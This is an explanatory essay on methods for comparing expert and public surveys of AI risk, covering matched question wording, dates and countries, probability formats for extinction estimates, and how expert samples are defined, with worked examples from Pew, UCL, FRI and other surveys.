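# Comparing expert and public surveys on AI risk with matched samples and dates

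## What an expert–public gap is and why unmatched surveys distort it

Expert surveys on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) collect answers from people who build AI systems or study them for a living, while public surveys sample ordinary adults, usually in one country. The expert–public gap on a question is the experts' answer minus the public's. On questions about concern, a negative gap means the experts are less worried than the public.

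Some questions measure attitudes on a verbal or rating scale, such as how worried respondents are or whether they expect more benefit than harm. For others, respondents forecast the probability or date of a defined event.

Polling institutes, universities, think tanks, companies and governments all run public surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies of attitudes to AI, 189 of them surveys of the public. Expert surveys are rarer, and academics and non-profit research groups run most of them. No register of AI experts exists, so the researchers first have to build a sampling frame (the list of people they can invite), typically from people who have published at large AI conferences.

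Policymakers have reasons to care about both groups. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that policymakers turn to experts when a technology is new and its effects are uncertain. Public opinion affects whether people will accept a policy or the technology itself. In MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*, Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, warned that without a public consensus in favour of advanced AI, people could come to see its development as illegitimate, or there could be a political backlash.

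People cite the gap between experts and the public in debates about AI, but they draw different lessons from it. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, found that non-experts expected faster automation than experts did, and suggested that public expectations might need dampening. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found experts more positive about AI than the public, and argued that developers must understand and address the difference if their work is to match society's priorities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to attributing public mistrust to ignorance. Each of these lessons assumes that the measured gap has the right sign and roughly the right size.

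### Splitting the observed gap into terms

Write E(q, t, c) for the average answer that experts would give to question q at date t in country c, and P(q, t, c) for the public's. Suppose an analyst takes one published expert survey, with conditions q₁, t₁ and c₁, and one published public survey, with conditions q₂, t₂ and c₂, and subtracts:

observed gap = E(q₁, t₁, c₁) − P(q₂, t₂, c₂)

The two figures come from different groups, which is the point of the exercise. They may also come from different questions, dates and countries. The analyst wants the gap under matched conditions. With the public survey's conditions as the standard, that is:

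matched gap = E(q₂, t₂, c₂) − P(q₂, t₂, c₂)

To connect the two, change the experts' conditions one at a time, and add and subtract the answer at each stage:

observed gap = matched gap
+ [E(q₁, t₁, c₁) − E(q₂, t₁, c₁)], the question term
+ [E(q₂, t₁, c₁) − E(q₂, t₂, c₁)], the date term
+ [E(q₂, t₂, c₁) − E(q₂, t₂, c₂)], the country term

Each intermediate answer appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The equation therefore holds for any numbers whatever.

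This breakdown depends on two choices. The first is the order of the changes. Changing the date before the question would give different individual terms, though the same total. The second is which survey's conditions serve as the standard. If an analyst used the expert survey's conditions, the terms would describe the public instead, and the matched gap might differ, because the two groups may not react the same way to a new wording or to two years of news. A matched gap is therefore always specific to stated conditions. E and P also stand for the averages of whole groups, but a real survey reaches only some of their members, and an unrepresentative sample adds an error that none of the three terms covers.

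Example (all numbers invented):

Suppose a pollster in country A asks adults in 2026 how concerned they are that AI will cause serious harm, and finds that 55% are "somewhat" or "very" concerned. The only available expert survey was conducted in country B in 2024, and its figure of 40% includes only those who were "very" concerned. The observed gap is −15 percentage points, and a newspaper reports that experts are less concerned than the public.

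Now suppose that someone could repeat the expert survey with one condition changed each time.

| Question | Date | Country | Experts concerned | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey's | 2024 | B | 40% | |
| Public survey's | 2024 | B | 52% | question: 40 − 52 = −12 |
| Public survey's | 2026 | B | 58% | date: 52 − 58 = −6 |
| Public survey's | 2026 | A | 61% | country: 58 − 61 = −3 |

Under matched conditions, 61% of experts and 55% of the public are concerned, a gap of +6 points. The equation balances: 6 − 12 − 6 − 3 = −15. Experts are therefore more worried than the public, the opposite of what the newspaper reported.

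Only one of the four expert figures, the 40%, was published, and nobody collected the other three. An analyst who reads both reports can see that the survey conditions differ, but not how many percentage points this changes the result. A small observed gap can still hide a large real one, because the effects of those conditions can offset it.

The gap between experts and the public can reverse direction when the question changes. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that 39% of experts and 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs overall, while 62% of experts and 33% of adults expected it to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers. Comparing the experts' answer about truck drivers with the public's answer about jobs overall would show almost no gap, 62% against 64%.

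Unmatched comparisons remain common, often because nothing better is available. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 with AI researchers who answered a survey in 2023. Any difference between the two groups also reflects more than two years of change in AI and the audience's choice to attend a talk on the subject.

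### Harmonisation before and after collection

Harmonisation means making two surveys comparable in question, population, date and country. Researchers can design the surveys to match before collecting answers or adjust the data afterwards.

Before collecting data, researchers can write one questionnaire and give it to both groups in the same countries on the same days. Then q₁ = q₂, t₁ = t₂ and c₁ = c₂, so all three terms are zero and don't need to be estimated. A paired survey is a study that reports an expert sample and a public sample side by side on shared questions. Not every paired survey matches all three conditions; some may use the same wording but different dates, or the same dates but different countries.

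Even completely matched survey conditions don't solve every problem. The same words can mean different things to an engineer and a retired teacher, and experts who ignore the invitation are still missing from the results. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, put the same statements to 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025, which removed differences in wording. But they recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a site where people swap survey answers, so neither group is a random sample. They report that 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public would let companies train models on copyrighted work without consent. The direction of that gap is believable, but its exact size of 27 points is less so.

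Harmonisation before collection also does nothing for surveys that are already in print, and for those the only option is adjustment. An analyst can

- keep only the respondents from countries that both surveys cover;
- recompute one group's average as if it had the other group's mix of countries (standardisation);
- adjust respondents' weights step by step until a sample matches known totals for age, sex, education and so on (raking);
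- convert two answer scales to a common one;
- where one survey has run several times, estimate from the waves on either side what its respondents would have answered on the other survey's dates.

These adjustments depend on what the original researchers recorded. If they did not record respondents' countries, nobody can select or reweight by country. If the expert and public surveys each ran only once, there is no trend to interpolate. Differences in wording are the hardest to adjust for. Merging "somewhat" and "very" concerned is easy when the expert data contain both answers, and in the invented example, someone with the raw data might well have been able to recover the 52%. But if the experts had instead been asked about the probability of human extinction, reweighting could not convert their answers into a level of concern.

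### Early comparisons

Researchers compared experts with laypeople long before AI became a public issue. Brauner and colleagues cite work from 1998 on nuclear waste and a 2007 study of nanotechnology with 375 laypeople and 46 experts. In the nanotechnology study, the differences between the two groups reflected their values as well as their knowledge.

Walsh ran an early survey on AI with matched questions and dates. Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, he gave three groups the same list of 70 occupations, taken from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, and asked which were at risk from automation over the next two decades. On average, 200 AI researchers picked 31.1 occupations, 101 robotics specialists picked 29.0 and 473 non-experts picked 36.5. Walsh also asked when machines would have an even chance of doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The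 median answer was 2061 among AI researchers and 2039 among non-experts.

The survey used one questionnaire and a field period of just over two weeks, so the question and date terms vanish. Its weakness is the non-expert sample, which consisted of people who followed a link at the end of an article on The Conversation, a website on which academics write for a general audience. Of the site's readers, 85% have at least an undergraduate degree and 36% live in Australia. The article was about a poker program's victory over leading human players, and it also discussed the Frey and Osborne study. The non-experts' median count of 37 occupations equals the number that Frey and Osborne had themselves labelled as at risk. That may be a coincidence, or reading the article may have primed them. Either way, the gap of 5.4 occupations is between AI researchers and interested, well-educated readers, so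 it is weak evidence about a national public.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans but had no expert survey of their own. In the chapter on forecasts, the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, they compared the public's answers with those from a 2016 expert survey. They aggregated both sets of answers in the same way and found that the public gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, while the experts gave the same chance by 2061.

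The 35-year gap is large, but the two groups answered different questions. The public's definition required machines to beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The experts' definition required machines to beat all humans at all tasks, which would come later. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference explained such a large gap. They pointed to a July 2017 pilot survey in which Americans also gave early dates under what the two researchers described as the experts' definition. However, the pilot wording they print refers to "the average human", so it hardly tests the stricter definition. Walsh's results support their doubt somewhat better, because his AI researchers also gave 2061 under a definition that required only the level of a typical human. Wording may therefore have mattered little to experts, though the samples and averaging methods also differed.

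The same chapter gives an example of harmonising survey answers after collection. Asked to choose one expected outcome of high-level machine intelligence, 12% of Americans chose "extremely bad", an option that included possible human extinction. The experts spread probabilities over all the outcomes and gave "extremely bad" 9% on average. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is an average probability. Zhang and Dafoe therefore scored the outcomes from −2 to 2, multiplied each expert's probabilities by the scores, added up the products and averaged over the experts. The experts' score was mildly positive, at 0.08, and the public's was mildly negative, at −0.17.

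That puts both groups on one scale, but their tasks still differ. A person who sees a 40% chance of a good outcome (scored 1), a 30% chance of a neutral one (0) and a 30% chance of a bad one (−1) would score 0.1 on the experts' form. The same person would tick "good" on the public's form and score 1. In addition, 18% of the public chose "I don't know", which has no score on this scale.

In 2021 a team that included Zhang and Dafoe published a survey of 524 researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and compared the results with the 2016 expert survey and the 2018 public one. By then, much of the interest had moved from forecasts to governance, such as whom researchers trusted to shape AI. International and scientific organisations were among the more trusted. Later researchers can copy the questions from a published public survey, which can remove the part of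 the gap caused by different questions but not the part caused by different dates, since the public had already answered in 2018.

Four more recent paired surveys supply most of the evidence on AI risk:

- At the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, McClain and colleagues put shared questions to US adults and US-based AI experts in the second half of 2024.
- At University College London (UCL), O'Donovan and colleagues put questions from 2023 surveys of the UK public to AI researchers worldwide in the summer of 2024, and checked whether those based in the UK answered differently.
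- At RWTH Aachen, a German technical university, Brauner and colleagues had 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public rate short scenarios about what AI might do.
- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of the Forecasting Research Institute puts forecast questions to experts, to the US public and to superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions; in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from mid-2026, the median expert gave a serious AI-caused harm event by 2050 a probability of 62%, and the public 35%.

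## Choosing a question that both groups understand in the same way

LEAP's experts assigned a higher probability than the public to a serious harm event caused by AI, while the experts in the Aachen survey viewed AI more favourably than the public. These results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. An analyst therefore has to decide what to compare before matching dates or countries.

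### Five kinds of risk question

Surveys of AI risk measure at least five things. The wordings below are illustrations.

| What the question measures | Possible wording | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you about AI? | Whether the person thinks harm is likely, or grave, or both |
| Perceived severity | If an AI system shut down the power grid, how bad would that be? | How likely the person thinks it is |
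| Balance of risk and benefit | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks? | Whether the person expects a lot of both or little of either |
| Priority among risks | Which one risk of AI worries you most? | How much even that risk worries the person |
| Probability of a defined event | How likely is it that an AI system will cause 1,000 deaths by 2050? | What else the person expects from AI, good or bad |

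One person can easily think an event is more likely than another person does and still be less worried about AI. Imagine an engineer who gives the event in the last row a 60% chance. She also expects large gains in medicine and trusts regulators to respond to accidents, so she says she is "not too worried". A retired teacher gives the same event a 20% chance, but he expects little benefit from AI for himself and sees no way to influence it, so he says he is "very worried".

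Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives an example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A journalist on a podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said that she had to be an optimist, then gave a figure of about 15%. On a verbal scale she might have counted as unworried, but her figure is five times the median that AI experts gave in FRI's forecasting tournament.

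A single question about the balance of risk and benefit can hide differences between experts and the public. Someone who expects great risks and great benefits may answer "about equal", and so may someone who expects neither. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who sorted respondents by how much risk and how much benefit they saw. Of the scientists, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of a public sample. Only 0.2% of the scientists were indifferent, compared with 3.1% of the public.

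Priority questions make people rank their worries, so a risk can come low on the list and still seem serious to them. Only about 3% of the researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, but the question didn't measure how many of the others also worry about it. People can also give high priority to a risk they think is unlikely. The median superforecaster in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Yet when FRI asked the superforecasters to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts against several global risks, they gave AI the largest share. They may have thought that others were already spending enough on the rest.

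The choice of question depends on the claim. To find out whether people would accept a technology, an analyst needs to ask how concerned they are or how they weigh its benefits against its risks. Finding out which group expects more harm requires asking both groups for probabilities. An analyst interested in both questions can report the gap between experts and the public on each measure.

### Checks on a shared question

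Both groups should see the same question wording and the same answer options in the same order. If only one questionnaire has a neutral midpoint, some of the gap between the groups' answers will come from people who wanted the midpoint but couldn't choose it.

People attach different numbers to answer options such as "likely" and "unlikely". Some organisations publish schemes that tie each phrase to a range of percentages. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that readers' interpretations matched such a scheme more closely when they saw numbers, alone or beside the words, than when they saw only the words. Readers who saw numbers also distinguished low from high probabilities more reliably. The result applies only partly to surveys, because the participants interpreted other people's probabilities and survey respondents have to give their own. It is still a good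 reason to print numbers beside any verbal scale of likelihood.

The treatment of "don't know" can decide a result by itself. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their work. Among academic researchers 47% said yes, and in a 2023 poll of the UK public by Public First 37% did, a gap of 10 points. But 25% of the public and only 5% of the researchers answered "don't know". Leave those people out, and assume that academics were undecided as often as researchers in general:

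academics: 47 ÷ 95 = 49.5%
public: 37 ÷ 75 = 49.3%

The gap has almost disappeared, but this calculation assumes that the undecided would have split like everyone else, and they might not have. The public's figure would have been 37% if none of them had chosen explicit permission and 62% if all of them had. For academics, the range is 47% to 52%. So we can't tell from these figures which group is keener on explicit permission. A shared questionnaire should offer "don't know" to both groups or to neither. If it is offered, the analyst should report the gap with and without those answers.

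A question about likelihood also needs an end date. Without it, one respondent may be thinking of the next decade and another of the next few centuries. In a project that followed the XPT, FRI brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Over the next 1,000 years, the figures were 40% and 30%. The 1,000-year question also covered more outcomes, including the loss of at least half the human population along with a large fall in wellbeing, so the date was not the only change, but much of the disagreement was clearly about timing.

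The definition of the harm also affects how far apart the two groups appear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which summarises the XPT, reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, they gave 20% and 9%. The expert median was therefore six times the superforecaster median for extinction and about twice as high for catastrophe, although the gap in percentage points was larger for catastrophe (11 points, against 5 for extinction).

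Some surveys deliberately leave terms undefined. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, but they did not define AGI because the field disputes its meaning. They acknowledge that researchers probably understand such terms more technically than the public does. This is acceptable in a survey of one group, but in a comparison the experts might be judging a system that can do any cognitive task while the public judges a better chatbot. A shared question should include a threshold, such as a number of deaths, and a definition of what counts as caused by AI.

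What respondents read beforehand is part of the question too. XPT forecasters received background documents, and the one on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. They then spent months debating in teams. According to Rodriguez and Harris's interview, the AI experts' figure for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% in that time, though Karger was unsure whether argument or the news had caused the change. A separate public sample, which took an ordinary survey, gave 2%. The gap between the experts and the public is therefore 4 points using the experts' first answers and 1 point using their last. The first answers are the closer match to a survey that people fill in once.

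Differences in language are easy to overlook because AI researchers usually publish in English. The UCL survey was available only in English, although its respondents worked in 92 countries. Public surveys normally use the national language, so a comparison outside the English-speaking world may be between answers to an English question and answers to a translated one. "Concerned" is hard to translate because it can mean either worried or involved.

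Finally, researchers should pretest the questionnaire in both groups. A simple way is to ask a dozen people from each to put every question into their own words and explain how they reached an answer. If the engineers and the laypeople describe different questions, the wording needs work. Where doubt remains about two wordings, A and B, researchers can assign them at random within each group and calculate

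(E_A − E_B) − (P_A − P_B)

with E and P again standing for the two groups' averages. If the result is close to zero, the gap is about the same under either wording. If it is large, any gap holds only for the wording that produced it.

### Percentages, odds and the risk of extinction

FRI's best-known experiment on answer format covers only the public, not experts. Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who were therefore better educated than the public as a whole. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, describes them as largely from the UK and the US.

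In the first survey, participants gave their probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

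| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | From any cause | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, as a percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Public, as a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, as a percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, as 1-in-X after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The often-quoted fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, is for extinction from any cause, not from AI alone. The estimate for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

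Replacing percentages with odds may not fully explain this effect, although people often describe it that way, because FRI also changed the list of examples and the participants were answering for a second time. Some of them may have taken their number from the list. When FRI later removed the rarest events from it, several people chose the lowest probability that remained, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. He could not tell whether they misjudged small probabilities or only wanted to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, their answer was really a verbal one, and the number depended on where the list ended.

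Examples don't always push an estimate down. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure is about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's answer to one question, but it shows that a reference event can improve an estimate as well as distort it.

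To separate the effect of using odds instead of percentages from the effect of using everyday examples instead of rare ones, researchers would need to test all four combinations. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed two of them: percentages with lightning and the presidency as the rare examples, and odds with everyday examples such as a roll of a die.

The more serious omission for comparing experts with the public is that FRI had not tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters by the time of the 2024 interview. When both groups answer in percentages, the experts' figure for AI-caused extinction is 1.5 times the public's. If experts still gave 3% under the odds version, their figure would be 900,000 times the public's. If their estimates shrank by the same factor as the public's, the ratio would remain 1.5. An FRI employee, commenting on the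 announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, because most had already formed a view, and on superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but another commenter pointed out in reply that even a much weaker effect could cut the experts' figure by several orders of magnitude.

Repeating the experiment with experts would show how much the question format changes their answers, but not which format is more accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers need to ask about rare events with known frequencies. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five topics for its next research. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats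 give more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether this result would hold up.

For now, an analyst should compare estimates of extinction only if both groups used the same format and saw the same examples. This matters less for forecasts in the middle of the range, such as LEAP's for a serious harm event. Two people who both mean "very unlikely" can write 1% and one in a million, which differ by a factor of 10,000, but two people who both mean "a bit more likely than not" can't give answers that differ by such a large factor.

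### A question about what panelists will say

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, had a different problem. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in a new way. In the rapid one, it does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, in 2030, as the best match for reality, rather than giving the probability of each scenario.

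On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. When FRI published the results in November 2025, it presented these figures as chances, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, objected. One of them, who writes under a pseudonym, set out the main error: titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that a predicted share of votes equals a probability only for a respondent who is certain that the panel will judge correctly. To see why, let p be a respondent's probability that the rapid scenario will be the best match. Let a be the share of panelists who would choose it if it were, and b the share who would choose it even if it were not. Then

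expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a is 100% and b is 0%, the expected share is p. Otherwise the same 23% can stand for very different beliefs. With invented values for a and b:

| Would choose "rapid" if it is the best match (a) | Would choose it anyway (b) | Probability behind an answer of 23% (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 70% | 10% | 22% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |

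Even this assumes that respondents reported the average share they expected. Someone who sees a 51% chance of a leap that nobody could overlook, and otherwise expects little progress, might enter either 51%, the average, or 100%, the most likely single outcome. A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing a third quantity, the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice.

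In a comment under titotal's post, an earlier critic distinguishes the problem with vote shares from a simpler one: FRI had left out the words "best matching", though a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true. FRI accepted the simpler point quickly. The problem with vote shares took longer to settle, but by 2 December 2025 FRI had rewritten both the report and its forum announcement. In both, FRI now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that reality is closest to the rapid scenario.

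The critic had also argued that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress and left no option for people who expected less. FRI kept the scenarios. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The critic, though, thought it was close to AGI. If people who follow AI closely can read the same scenario so differently, a comparison with the public needs a more concrete one.

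FRI used this unusual format because nobody can look up whether progress was "rapid". The researchers needed another standard for scoring and rewarding answers, and chose the panel's later judgement. Researchers call this an intersubjective measure. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run forecasting questions. A third had no incentive to be accurate, a third earned money according to the actual outcome, and a third predicted what superforecasters would say. The last two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. This is decent evidence that predicting other people's judgements can make forecasters try harder, but a predicted vote share is still not a probability.

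Asking respondents to predict experts' answers is a bad choice for a paired survey. Experts would be predicting their colleagues' answers, while members of the public would be predicting the answers of people they don't know. A gap between the two groups could then come from different beliefs about AI or about AI experts.

### Whether to ask for forecasts at all

O'Donovan and colleagues object to any survey that asks AI researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. They single out a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They argue that such surveys treat researchers as having special access to the future and hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. They cite work in the sociology of technology that describes the people closest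 to a technology as often more uncertain about it than people one step removed. If so, a percentage reported without that uncertainty is especially misleading about experts' views.

They also argue that a question about extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They define risks broadly as possible threats to things people value, such as livelihoods, markets and democracy. Their own main question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, including hype, lost skills and the power of a few companies. A respondent who worries most about one of these can't express that by giving a probability of extinction.

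Researchers can answer part of this criticism by publishing the full spread of forecasts, since a median hides disagreement, as does an average on a scale of concern. They can also ask for reasons. LEAP's forecasters wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves. The point about excluded risks is harder to answer, because whoever writes a forecast question chooses which harm to ask about. An open question avoids this, but researchers then have to group the answers, and an engineer and a teacher who both write "misuse" may mean different things.

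The main argument for forecasts is that people can compare them with what happens. If 60% of a group are worried about AI, no later event will show whether they were right. The term "superforecaster" also depends on scored questions, since Murphy and colleagues apply it mostly to people who finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Some philosophers and economists, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, doubted that one-off events have probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this dispute in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, but reply that forecasters can become measurably better at predicting unique political events.

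Researchers can score forecasts against what happened, which they can't do with answers to attitude questions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI scored answers to 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did substantially better than educated members of the public, though both underestimated progress in AI.

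Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that politicians who debate AI risk already rely on some guess about its size, and that publishing a number at least lets others see and dispute it. He compares this with the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s.

These arguments are much weaker for extinction, the outcome O'Donovan and colleagues object to most. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity did go extinct, and the scores would barely differ if it didn't. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If a bad outcome doesn't happen, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 1 in 30 million scores practically zero. The two differ by less than a thousandth on a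 scale from 0 to 1, so even decades of results could hardly show which forecaster had the better judgement.

The forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Accuracy on short-run questions may not help much in judging long-run forecasts, because people in the XPT who disagreed strongly about long-run risk gave surprisingly similar short-run forecasts.

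There is therefore a good case for using forecast questions about defined events that will resolve within a few years. These are also the events that experts and laypeople can most easily picture in the same way. A probability of extinction by 2100 is closer to an attitude expressed as a number, so analysts should treat a gap between the two groups' probabilities as cautiously as a gap in their concern.

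## Deciding who counts as an expert and making both samples representative

Even a well-designed question produces a misleading gap between experts and the public if the people who answer it don't represent their groups. This problem is manageable for the public because a census counts adults and records their age, sex and education. It is harder to manage for AI experts because nobody counts them. They need no licence, no professional body enrols them all, and their work overlaps with statistics, robotics, linguistics and economics. Some of those who know most about the newest systems work for companies that publish little. People can also disagree about whether a lawyer who has spent ten years on AI regulation counts as an expert.

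Researchers look for experts through public records such as papers, talks and staff pages, and each type of record leaves out different people.

### Three lists of experts

For the Pew survey, McClain and colleagues compiled a list of authors and speakers from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York and meetings on ethics and government. After removing people who lived outside the US, they had 8,377 names and invited the 7,933 whose email addresses they could find.

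O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL recruited researchers through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They took 43,325 papers from four AI categories, submitted between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of the 165,226 authors, chosen at random. They preferred arXiv to a database of journal articles because researchers in companies and the public sector use it too, but 77% of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

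LEAP's organisers wanted prominent people whom policymakers might consult. Murphy and colleagues built four lists:

- computer scientists with highly cited papers or top-rated conference papers;
- economists known for work on AI and technology, or who belong to a standing panel of leading US economists;
- industry staff who contributed to leading AI models, or who do technical work at AI companies that have raised at least $500 million;
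- research staff at think tanks that work on AI policy.

They also let invitees recommend others, and asked each for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

| Survey | On the list and approached | Took part | Share | Mostly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 7,933 | 1,013 | 12.8% | Experts abroad; people who neither publish nor speak at these conferences |
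| UCL | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% | People who don't post papers on arXiv, including many in business and policy |
| LEAP | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | Less prominent researchers; staff of small companies; civil servants |

LEAP's full panel had 339 experts, 59 of whom apparently came from outside the four lists, for example through recommendations. Participation differed greatly between the lists, with 10.9% of the policy staff taking part compared with 3.5% of the industry staff. The organisers also had trouble finding industry staff, because their business database had no contact details for 3 of the 10 best-funded companies.

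An engineer who has spent five years building recommendation systems at a small firm, but has never published or given a talk, has no chance of being invited to any of these surveys. There may be a great many such engineers.

A list can also include people who know little about AI. Of the UCL respondents, 75% said their job mostly involved AI and 20% said "somewhat", but 4.7% said "slightly" and 32 people said "not at all". Pew asked people whether their work related "in any way" to AI, which is an easy test to pass. Its list also mixes speakers at trade fairs, some of whom presumably sell AI products, with researchers who study AI's harms, so the average answer depends on how many people from each group responded.

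### How the definition of an expert moves the answer

Surveys of AI experts have always had this difficulty. For an early poll, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom invited people from a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, two 2012 conferences on AGI, and a Greek association that admits only published AI researchers. The theorists did little technical work and often doubted claims of easy progress, while the AGI participants thought the field should return to the goal of general intelligence. All of these people could count as AI experts, but there is no reason to expect the same forecasts from each group.

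A more recent survey, from February 2026, covered people who work on AI safety. The organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers warned that people who work on existential risk have probably already concluded that it deserves attention.

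Published AI researchers seem to give lower figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave catastrophic outcomes from AI more than a 10% chance, which would put their median at or below 10%. However, the summit question covered any cause, not only AI, and its wording was open to interpretation. One attendee put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Some of the difference between 25% and 10% must therefore come from the questions.

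Field's own survey avoids this problem because everyone rated the same statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
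| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 2.98 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 3.92 |

On the first statement, the average of 3.13 is slightly on the side of agreement. Had the three named groups counted equally, it would have been

(1.57 + 3.27 + 3.57) ÷ 3 = 2.80,

which is slightly on the side of disagreement. Nobody needs to change their mind for "experts think the risks are overstated" to become "experts think the risks are not overstated". The third statement is sturdier, because all three groups agree with it.

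The averages for safety researchers probably come from just seven people, though, because for all nine statements in the survey they are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7). Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The difference could have been much larger or smaller with a different group of seven.

These were ratings of agreement, and the summit attendees gave probabilities, so the two results can't go on one scale.

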